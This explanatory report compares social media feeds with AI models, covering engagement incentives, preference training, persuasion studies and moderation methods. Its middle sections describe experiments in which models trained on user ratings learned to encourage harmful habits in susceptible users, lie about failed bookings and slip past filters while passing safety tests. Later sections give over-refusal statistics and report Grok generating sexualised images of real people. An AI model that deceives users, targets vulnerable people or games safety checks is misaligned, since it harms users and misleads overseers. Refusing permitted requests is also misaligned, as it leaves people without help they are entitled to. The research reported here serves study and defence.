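Press reports from late 2025 suggest that usage figures influenced decisions at OpenAI. The New York Times reported in November that OpenAI had released an update to its GPT-4o model after a test in which users were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI later withdrew the update for being too agreeable. The Times also reported an internal goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees to improve ChatGPT partly through better use of "user signals", such as one-click ratings of replies. These accounts rely on internal messages and on people who worked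 there. They make it likely that return rates influenced at least one release, but they don't show that OpenAI trains its models to bring people back.

The public statements still matter, since employees, journalists and regulators can hold a company to them. However, a company could sincerely train its model to benefit users and still drift towards optimising for engagement, if it decides what to release partly by how many people return.

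### Who pays for a longer conversation

A social media company earns money from advertisements placed among posts, so it usually earns more when a user scrolls further. The incentives of a company that provides an assistant depend on who pays for it, because every reply takes substantial computing.

These invented figures show how a company's incentives depend on whether subscriptions or advertisements fund its assistant. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. The company keeps $15 if the subscriber gets 500 replies that month, but loses $10 if they get 3,000. It wants the subscriber to renew, but would prefer that they use the assistant less. Now suppose a free user sees advertisements that bring in an average of two cents per reply. The company then makes an average of one cent per reply, so it earns more from longer conversations.

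OpenAI argues that subscriptions align its interests with its users', because people will keep paying if ChatGPT helps them. This is at least partly right, since a subscription removes the direct reward for prolonging use, which feeds have always had. But subscriptions still reward attachment, because someone who feels unable to manage without an assistant will renew as reliably as someone who finds it useful. A company that wants to impress investors may also welcome heavy use, even when it loses money on each reply.

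Advertising, which OpenAI introduced for some ChatGPT users in 2026, makes assistants more like feeds. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers if the company had trained it to generate advertising revenue. The Model Spec commitment rules that out for ChatGPT's replies. But OpenAI could keep its answers free of advertisers' influence and still earn more when people ask more questions. Only the commitment's phrase about time on site covers that incentive, and only when the extra time doesn't benefit the user.

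Two years earlier, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) had warned in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that AI companies could exploit users' dependence as part of their business model, much as social media companies maximise the time users spend on their platforms to sell advertising.

### Memory and personal profiles

Feeds are designed to be personalised, whereas most early assistants treated everyone alike at the start of a conversation. Developers have since added memory, which lets an assistant use what a user told it in earlier conversations.

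*Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, by Miranda Bogen, describes several ways to personalise an assistant. The software can give the model more of the current conversation, retrieve old chats or summaries of them, extract individual facts about the user, or build a detailed profile that includes predicted preferences. Bogen worked on AI policy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy organisation.

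Kirk and colleagues write personalisation as a change from estimating p(word | earlier words), as an ordinary language model does, to estimating p(word | earlier words, user). Two people who type the same question may therefore receive different answers.

Bogen argues that companies want their assistants to have memory partly because it makes customers less likely to leave. Language models from different developers do much the same things, and a user can switch when a rival releases a better one. Switching is harder when the old assistant has stored details of the user's job, family and medical history that the new one lacks. Social media platforms keep users mainly because their friends are there, whereas an assistant can keep them through the information it has stored about them. Even a company without advertisements has this motive, and Bogen expects computing costs to push companies towards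 making money from the data.

Leaving would be easier if people could see and delete what an assistant has stored. In tests by Bogen's team, products sometimes kept memories they had reported as deleted. One reader could not reproduce this with ChatGPT, so it is unclear how common the fault is. Deleting a stored fact may also leave behind the conversation it came from, which the user has to delete separately.

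Memory makes assistants more like feeds but does not by itself make them maximise engagement. A feed uses a person's history directly to predict what they will click on. An assistant adds the history to the model's input text, and the effect depends on what the developer trained the model to do with it. A model trained to be useful could remember an allergy and suggest a safer recipe, while one trained to prolong conversations could remember a recent divorce and bring it up whenever the user was about to leave.

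Even with full access to the data, the good and bad effects may be hard to separate. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may come to depend on a personalised assistant because it is so useful. Usefulness and dependence would both show up as more return visits.

### Companions and work assistants

The comparison with feeds fits companion products best. Someone who talks to an AI character for company has no task to finish, so the developer is selling the conversation itself, and more of it looks like success. Nie and colleagues distinguish social chat from assistants that people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful. Developers turn to engagement as a measure of companionship partly because they can't test it against problems with known answers, as they can test knowledge.

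Training the characters for companionship also weakened other skills. Version 7 solved 50.5% of a standard set of difficult mathematics problems, while the Llama model it came from solved 68.0%. A company whose customers pay for mathematics or programming would be reluctant to accept that loss.

At work, users and their employers can judge an assistant by more than engagement. A programmer can run the code it writes, and would usually prefer one correct answer to ten messages of pleasant discussion. The employer who pays for the subscription may not care whether the staff enjoy using it. Engagement can still be informative, since people tend to stop using a tool that fails, but longer conversations may mean that the assistant keeps getting things wrong.

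In practice, many products are part assistant and part companion. Meta does not present its general assistant as a companion, but judges it partly by return visits. OpenAI's examples of good use include explaining lab results, giving a pep talk before a difficult meeting and helping someone who feels stuck to sort out their thoughts. The same person may use ChatGPT for a spreadsheet and for comfort, and a company that measures only return visits will record both in the same way. It therefore makes more sense to ask what people use an assistant for than whether the company calls it a companion.

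### What the companies have not disclosed

Meta's papers are unusually open, but they leave out which activity counts as engagement, how Meta ranks engagement against other goals when deciding on a release, and the name of the assistant in the second study. Nie and colleagues also call the methods behind Character.AI and Replika, two of the best-known companion services, opaque.

For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the missing facts are mostly about how the companies make decisions. OpenAI has said that it watches return visits, but it has not said whether a fall in them would stop a release that was better for users. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic or Google applies a similar test, or whether any of the three companies predicts return visits before choosing a system prompt, as Meta does. They also do not know whether the employees responsible for advertising revenue have a say in how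 a model is trained. Outsiders cannot answer these questions by reading an assistant's replies, because a friendly suggestion to continue could come from an engagement target, from annotators who liked such suggestions, or from a user who asked for them.

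## What changes when a system writes content instead of choosing it?

Suppose that a feed and an assistant are both optimized to bring users back within a day, and that worried users come back more often than contented ones. This flaw in the target could lead the feed to show alarming posts that people have already written, and the assistant to write something new and alarming in reply to a user.

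### Selecting and generating

Let C be a feed's candidate pool, and let s(u, x) be the score of a post x for a user u. The feed puts the highest-scoring post first:

top post = the x in C with the highest s(u, x)

If the score is badly wrong, the top post may be the worst one in C, but no worse. Even if the score favoured posts that encourage smoking, a user whose pool contained no such posts would not see any.

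An assistant has no C. The probability that it gives a particular reply y is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens:

p(y | conversation) = p(token 1 | conversation) × p(token 2 | conversation, token 1) × …

With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each step, the number of possible 200-token replies is a 1 followed by a thousand zeros. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a trained model gives them almost no probability. Preference training then changes the probabilities. Developers often penalise the model for straying too far from where it started, and in the ideal case the result is:

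new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(reward of y / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A smaller β lets training change the model's behavior more. Suppose a model gives an honest reply 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time. If the reward model scores the flattering reply five points higher and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of that reply by about 148, so the model now flatters 60% of the time. An error in the reward can therefore make a very rare reply common.

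*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated user, a 23-year-old who hoped to become a fashion model, asked a chatbot about smoking to stay thin. The chatbot replied that "you'd be a fool not to try". People have surely posted similar advice online, but this reply was about the user's own career and reasons.

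A feed can only show posts that already exist, but the worst post on a large platform can be very bad. A feed can also do harm with posts that are harmless individually, for instance by showing someone a hundred of them about dieting. Most replies from a well-trained assistant are much milder than the worst of social media, but an assistant with a faulty objective could produce harmful content that isn't already in circulation.

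### Amplification, replacements and authors

Critics often accuse feeds of amplifying harmful posts. To test the accusation, researchers compare a post's reach under the platform's ranking with its reach under another rule, usually chronological order:

amplification = reach under the ranking ÷ reach under the other rule

A post that reaches 3,000 people under the ranking and 1,000 in chronological order has an amplification of three. People can dispute the chronological baseline, since it depends on whom each user follows, but the post exists either way. An assistant's reply doesn't exist until the assistant writes it, so its baseline reach is zero and the ratio cannot be calculated. The measure works for assistants only when they search the web and choose among existing pages.

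Researchers can still measure what difference an assistant makes, but they have to choose another comparison. They could compare its reply with an earlier version's reply to the same question, or with what the user would otherwise have read. The choice can change the conclusion, because an answer in which a fifth of the claims are false is worse than a good encyclopaedia article but may be better than a campaign leaflet. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about political persuasion, where much of what people hear from campaigners is already selective or misleading.

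When a feed drops its top post, the next one moves up and the user rarely notices. An assistant, as Appel observed, usually presents a single output, so it has no next one to show. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"*, conclude that developers must prevent or redirect generated content at the moment of creation, whereas platforms can take existing content down. A developer that blocks a reply has to refuse the request, send a standard message or have the model try again. A refusal may leave a legitimate question unanswered. A second attempt comes from the same parameters, so it may have the same fault, and generating several drafts helps only if one of them is good.

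Posts on a feed have authors other than the platform. The platform can suspend them, reduce what they earn, or change the ranking and wait for them to respond. An AI developer has no outside author to punish or persuade, because its own model writes the replies. This makes some problems easier to fix, since a new version of the model changes the replies to everyone at once. It also gives the developer direct influence over what the replies say, while a platform can influence what posts say only indirectly. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Whether the law should treat the developer as the author of a reply is a separate question, because the user's prompt also shapes the reply and nobody at the company reads it before the user does.

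### How models learned to single out susceptible users

In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a faulty objective shapes what a model writes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they studied what a model would learn if its developer trained it on users' thumbs up and thumbs down instead of paid annotators' judgments. Experiments on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so they used other language models to simulate the users.

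The researchers mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, and others wanted advice on trying something harmful for the first time. Others asked for a booking, which the model's software tool then failed to make, and the rest asked about politics.

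At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad replies. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views.

For the conversations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. These users approved when the chatbot encouraged the habit, while the rest approved of sound advice. Before each conversation, the model received background on the user, which might suggest that the person was gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the others appropriate advice. It still treated susceptible users differently when the background did not call them gullible.

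When 2% of users are susceptible, the objective rewards a model for encouraging only them. A model that encouraged everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%, and one that encouraged nobody would miss some approval from the 2%. The resulting model is hard to catch because it behaves well with almost everyone. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

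Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed safety-training examples into the data, up to 75% of the total. The harmful behaviour hardly declined, but the model did better on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none worked best throughout. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. But the training objective was the same, and the model learned to talk users out of booking in subtler ways that the filter missed, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

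These experiments show that training on user ratings can produce targeting, but they don't show that any commercial assistant does it. The simulated users gave cruder feedback than most people would, and the background text made susceptible users easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it. That supports Meta's decision to keep its predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning for its AI characters.

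In a later study, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the models' own conversations with simulated users. The models became less honest when 10% of those users were biased. Eshuijs and colleagues trained eleven models with up to 14 billion parameters in three settings adapted from Williams and colleagues. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting, but more when giving general advice or discussing politics.

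To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Once the models were told to act as therapists, larger models no longer did worse. They did better only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed hints of it from the users' writing style, such as an obvious wish for approval. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at picking up hints and exploiting them. Of seven existing safety tests, only one, a test for sycophancy, usefully predicted which models would exploit users, and only in some settings.

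Neither study tested a share of susceptible users as small as 2%. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments, half of the users were susceptible. Their training method also compared several replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues instead chose the best and worst conversations from a large batch, which gives a rare harmful reply more chance of influencing the model. All these models are far smaller than today's leading ones.

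A feed can also single out susceptible people, such as by showing gambling videos to someone who keeps clicking on them. But it can only choose from existing videos, while the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment wrote encouragement to fit each user's situation.

### Does personal tailoring make assistants persuasive?

Many people worry that an assistant will use what it knows about someone to change that person's mind. The largest test of this idea is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group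 that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers varied how much the models knew about the participants, how large the models were, how they argued and what post-training they had received. Post-training is all training after pretraining, including preference training.

| What changed | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model, or the software choosing its replies, used personal information | +0.43 |
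| Ten times as much computing went into pretraining | +1.59 |
| The prompt told the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| A reward model picked the most persuasive of several drafts (openly available models) | +2.32 |
| A reward model picked the most persuasive of several drafts (leading commercial models) | +0.63 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaced its August 2024 version | +3.50 |

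The personal information included participants' opinions on the issue, their reasons, and details such as age, gender and party. Hackenburg and colleagues put it into prompts, trained models on it and used it to choose replies, but none of these methods added as much as one point. By contrast, two versions of GPT-4o that they believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, which they attribute to post-training.

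The more persuasive models mostly made more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the prompt asked for facts, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because a model told to invent facts made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. A developer who trained a model only to persuade could therefore make it less truthful without meaning to.

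The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary people. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In a separate test, people could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

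The AI wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say rather than from a better understanding of the person. But the restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment cannot prove that the number of claims made the difference.

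The effect of talking to AI also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. By then, human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

Other research on tailoring is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a finding by Salvi and colleagues that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes work in which GPT-4, given demographic information, outperformed human debaters. If the 81.2% comes from that comparison, it includes any advantage GPT-4 had over human debaters without that information. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests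 that tailoring may need information about personality or moral values. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that most experiments on AI persuasion concern public policy and use American or British participants.

The evidence therefore suggests that personal data is not the main source of AI's power to change political opinions. An assistant that knew nothing about its users could still persuade them by making many claims, some of them false.

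This evidence does not settle whether tailoring causes other kinds of harm. Every conversation in these experiments was already tailored in one sense, because the model answered what the participant had just written. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message by the same model, though a conversation also contains more text. The small average effect of personal data could also hide a large effect on a few people. If using personal data moved 2% of participants by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by 0.4 points, almost exactly what the researchers found. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an average across the public cannot rule out the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced.

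### Recombined text and creators who adapt

There is some truth in the objection that a language model only recombines its training text, which would make that text a kind of candidate pool. In the formula for preference training, a reply with an initial probability of zero stays at zero. Eshuijs and colleagues likewise stress that their training could reinforce only replies that a model already produced. In the therapy setting, two medium-sized models without safety training exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while medium-sized chat models did so very little. Safety training had apparently made harmful replies too rare for the faulty objective to reinforce.

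A model that recombines its training text can still produce new text, and harm often depends on when a sentence appears and who reads it. "Your flight is booked" must occur many times in any model's training text, and it is usually harmless. It becomes a lie when an assistant writes it to someone whose booking has just failed. A developer couldn't find that lie by reading all the training text, whereas a platform can, at least in principle, check every post in a candidate pool.

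Feeds also influence what people write. The pool C is fixed when a user opens the app, but over months it depends on the score, because creators write more of what does well. The Polish party that adapted to Facebook's formula would presumably not have written some of its negative posts under a different one, so the flaw in Facebook's ranking also led to new content. The limit on a feed's worst output therefore holds each time someone opens the app, but not for the platform over several years.

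Creators respond more slowly than a model does, and they can refuse. They have to notice that the ranking has changed, decide to go along with it and put their names to the result. They also need an audience, so a creator may write for anxious people in general but would rarely find it worthwhile to write for one anxious person, which an assistant can easily do.

Language models are also reducing the difference between feeds and assistants. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. A creator who uses a model can produce many versions of a post with little effort and keep the ones that rank highest, so the candidate pool may come to include more machine-generated text tailored to the ranking score.

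## What can be moderated when there is no pool of posts?

Social media moderators can compare a published post with the rules, decide what to do, and reverse that decision later. An assistant's reply usually exists only in one user's conversation, so some of the moderator's tools don't apply, while others work much as they do on a platform.

### What each tool acts on

| Tool | What it acts on in social media | What an assistant has |
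|---|---|---|
| Removal | A published post, which disappears for everyone | A reply that its only reader has usually seen already |
| Downranking | A post's position among other posts | A single reply, with no position to lose |
| Labels | A post, for instance one that fact-checkers dispute | A reply, to which the model or the product can add a warning |
| Account strikes | The person who wrote the post | The person who asked the question |
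| Notice and appeal | A decision about a post that both sides can look at | Mostly decisions about accounts |

Of the moderation tools, removal loses the most effectiveness when there is no pool of posts. Deleting a popular post early can keep a million people from seeing it, but deleting a reply from someone's chat history only stops that person from rereading it. The model can also make the same claim to the next user in different words, so a moderator has no fixed text to search for. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, ask that chatbots not regenerate content that a company has removed for good reason. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A developer could only approximate this. For example, it could block every reply that mentions a person whom the model has falsely accused of a crime, but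 that would also block true statements about that person.

Labels carry over to assistants more easily, but they become less independent. On a platform, a fact-checker or another user disputes what the author wrote, whereas an assistant's warning often comes from the same model that wrote the reply. That model won't flag a mistake it doesn't detect.

Developers therefore rely mainly on measures that act before the user sees a reply. Çetin and colleagues distinguish "moderating behaviour", which mostly means shaping the model in training, from "moderating content", which means adding filters around the finished model.

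### Refusals and safe completions

The simplest way to moderate behaviour is to train the model to refuse. The developer collects requests that the model should decline and rewards it for declining them. Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, explains why the company changed this approach. Intent is often unclear, especially in subjects like biology and computer security, where a researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. It might be safe to give both of them a general answer but not a detailed one.

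OpenAI's alternative, which it introduced with GPT-5, is to judge the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without practical detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which each reply receives two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

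OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not instructions. With invented scores, the formula would treat three possible replies like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| An overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a clearly unsafe reply earns little however helpful it is. A bare refusal also earns little, so the model learns to give whatever useful answer it safely can.

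To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They showed human reviewers both models' replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on topics related to illegal activity. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. Reviewers also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. Automated grading was slightly less favourable because the safe-completion model did a little worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

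Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways, so the difference may not be due entirely to its safety training.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

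Safe completions complicate the advice to change the objective instead of moderating. On a feed, moderating and changing the objective are separate jobs, because a platform can delete a post without touching the ranking score. OpenAI moderated by changing the objective when it reduced harmful replies by changing what it rewarded in training. But the safety score covers breaches of a content policy, such as help with crime or hate speech. Flattering someone about a bad business plan breaks no such rule, so this kind of training could make an assistant much safer without making it less sycophantic.

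### Classifiers and false alarms

Training makes harmful replies rarer but can't guarantee that none will appear. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that estimate whether a prompt or reply breaks a rule and can stop the reply. OpenAI, for example, combines trained refusals, classifiers, and later checks for abuse that got past both to counter misuse in computer security.

Classifiers face a problem that platforms also know well, which is that harmful content is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people have 1,000,000 conversations with an assistant and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

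correct flags = 95% of 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.5% of 999,900 ≈ 5,000

The classifier is right about 99.5% of the harmless conversations, yet it raises more than fifty false alarms for every harmful conversation it catches.

When moderation blocks something by mistake, users lose more on an assistant than on a feed, because no other reply replaces the blocked one. For example, someone who asked whether two medicines are safe to take together gets no answer.

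One solution is to recheck flagged conversations with a slower, more accurate classifier. If it reread the 5,095 flagged conversations, it might clear 98% of the harmless ones and mistakenly clear five of the harmful ones. That would leave 90 correct flags and 100 false alarms, and the slower classifier would have read only about one conversation in 200.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system of this kind, aimed particularly at requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A first check, which needs little computation, uses numbers the model already computes while writing its reply. If they look suspicious, a stronger classifier examines the prompt and reply together. Anthropic's previous system increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, though Anthropic found the rise in refusals was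 not statistically significant. The new system adds about 1% to computation and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use. Its technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that it uses a fortieth of the computation needed to run the classifier that reads both prompt and reply on every conversation.

Even at 0.05%, the million conversations in the example would produce about 500 false alarms, roughly five for each harmful conversation caught. Moderation can also take much more than 1% of computing. In late 2025 OpenAI reported that safety reasoning, in which a model checks content against a written policy, had taken up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers several products, including image and video generation.

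Models also refuse harmless requests when no classifier is involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often three of the company's models refused sensitive but acceptable test questions in seven languages.

| Model | False refusals without a system prompt | False refusals with the consumer app's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
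| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The app's system prompt made Fable 5.1 refuse a few more harmless questions, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff.

These averages can hide much higher rates of false refusal in a few professions. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them, but it didn't refuse any of the toxins either, so a low rate of false refusals is not always a good sign. A biologist using Sonnet 5 for this work would be refused far more often than the 0.59% average suggests.

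Some of this burden is deliberate. Anthropic blocks Fable 5.1 from searching compiled software for security flaws, knowing that some people have innocent reasons to ask, because attackers benefit from such searches more often than defenders. It allows the same search in source code, which defenders are more likely to have.

A developer can also reduce the harm from false alarms. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detected a request about computer security, Anthropic had the older Opus 4.8 answer instead. This is closer to downranking than a refusal is, because the user still got an answer, though possibly a weaker one.

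### Bans and crisis referrals

AI companies can ban accounts much as social media platforms do. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Misuse may not have grown eightfold, because Anthropic also bans people for reasons such as opening an account from a country it doesn't serve.

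A ban protects other people from the user. It makes sense for someone who keeps asking for help with fraud, but not for someone an assistant has encouraged to stop taking their medication, because it would punish them for what the model wrote.

For users who may be in danger, developers can use crisis referrals, in which the assistant or the product suggests a helpline or another source of human help. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content about self-harm and a slower reasoning model to review it. False alarms matter much less here than when blocking replies, because most people who see a helpline number they don't need can ignore it and carry on. Developers can therefore use a more sensitive classifier for referrals. But a helpline number doesn't make the rest of the conversation safe, and the assistant still has to respond to the user.

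### What users can notice and contest

When a platform removes a post, the person who wrote it knows what it said and can show it to others, ask which rule it broke and appeal. When an assistant refuses a request, the user can at least see the refusal, and outsiders can sometimes work out where it came from. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer many questions about them. Çetin and colleagues found a standard refusal notice in the code of Copilot's web page, which suggested that a separate filter had stopped the reply.

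Copilot initially refused 90% of Çetin and colleagues' election questions in English but only 28% of those in German. Three months later, the English rate had fallen to about 30%. The researchers could see the refusals, but they found little public information about how Microsoft decided what Copilot would refuse.

Replies that training has softened are harder to detect. If a developer's training led a model to leave out the strongest argument for an unpopular policy, the user would read a fluent answer with no sign of a gap. Even the developer might be unable to point to a missing sentence, because no moderator had deleted one.

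Appel acknowledges that downranking is also hard to see, but an author who suspects it can compare the reach of several posts, and the platform can record which ones it demoted. Training changes how the model answers many questions at once, so there is no separate decision about each reply for somebody to review later.

Developers can make some hidden measures visible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic had promised to tell people when it rejects or downgrades their requests because of national security concerns. A company can more easily attach such a notice to a classifier's decision, which happens at a particular moment, than to a habit the model learned in training.

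Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to false or harmful replies, get a response and, in severe cases, reach a human. This would help someone an assistant had defamed, because they would have a specific statement to complain about, but it would do less for a user who doesn't know what the assistant left out.

Existing appeals mostly concern accounts. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024. About 4% of appeals succeeded, but the figures don't show how many people who never appealed had a good case.

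An appeal also needs a rule to refer to. Carozza and Nossel point out that Meta publishes about 80 pages of rules for its social media platforms but just over three for its AI, and that OpenAI's usage guidelines are little more than 1,000 words. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution describe in far more detail how the models should behave. But those documents often require judgment about what would help the user, and it is harder to prove that a reply showed poor judgment than that a post contained nudity.

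### Where pools return

An assistant that answers entirely from its parameters has no candidate pool, but many products now combine an assistant with something that does.

The most common addition is web search. An assistant that looks something up chooses among existing pages, so people can try to influence it by planting pages for it to find. A group that wants to spread a false story about a vaccine could publish it on dozens of sites that look like local newspapers. The developer can then use the same tools as a social media platform: excluding a site, giving it less prominence or warning users about it. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company and its search provider block the addresses of pages with illegal or prohibited content.

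AI companies often depend on search engines for their indexes, as Çetin and colleagues note, so another company may do part of the moderation. Blocking a page doesn't remove what the model learned from it in training, and the assistant can still misreport a reliable page.

User-made characters, such as those on Meta's apps, create another pool, since each has an author, a description and an audience. Meta can delete a character that impersonates a real person, show it to fewer people or ban its author. These tools apply to the character but not to people's conversations with it. A character described only as a caring older brother could pass review and still tell a lonely teenager to stop seeing friends.

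Unlike a plain assistant, a feed of AI-generated videos has posts to remove and a ranking score to redesign, so the lessons of social media apply directly. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in 2025, let users scroll through videos that other people had made with the company's Sora 2 model. OpenAI has an extra opportunity to intervene because its own model generates the videos. It says it checks Sora 2's output step by step and blocks unsafe videos in real time, before anyone can post them.

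Some assistants also publish their replies. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can answer users publicly on X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, asking Grok to show the person pictured in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok often complied and posted the altered picture underneath the original. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

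X first responded as a platform would. It said it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But an image could spread before a moderator found it, and another user could request a new one in seconds. X then limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. In mid-January, it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

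Removing posts still mattered to the women whose pictures were already circulating, but only restricting what Grok would generate could stop new ones. Public posting made the abuse worse, but it also gave the victims evidence. If Grok had sent the pictures only to the people who requested them, most of the women would never have known there was anything to report.

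## Why is an assistant's objective slower to change than a feed's?

A platform can change what its feed favours by editing a few numbers. An AI developer who wants to change what an assistant learned from preference training usually has to train the model again, because that learning is stored in the model's parameters.

### Ranking weights as settings

Twitter adjusted its formula frequently and kept it outside the code it released in 2023. It had already updated the published version once when Narayanan wrote his commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* explains that each ranking weight in the code is a setting that defaults to zero, and that the real values came from separate files. The May 2026 release also left out the file of values, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

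X did not publish the values until 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab.

| Predicted action | Ranking weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43.2 |
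| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

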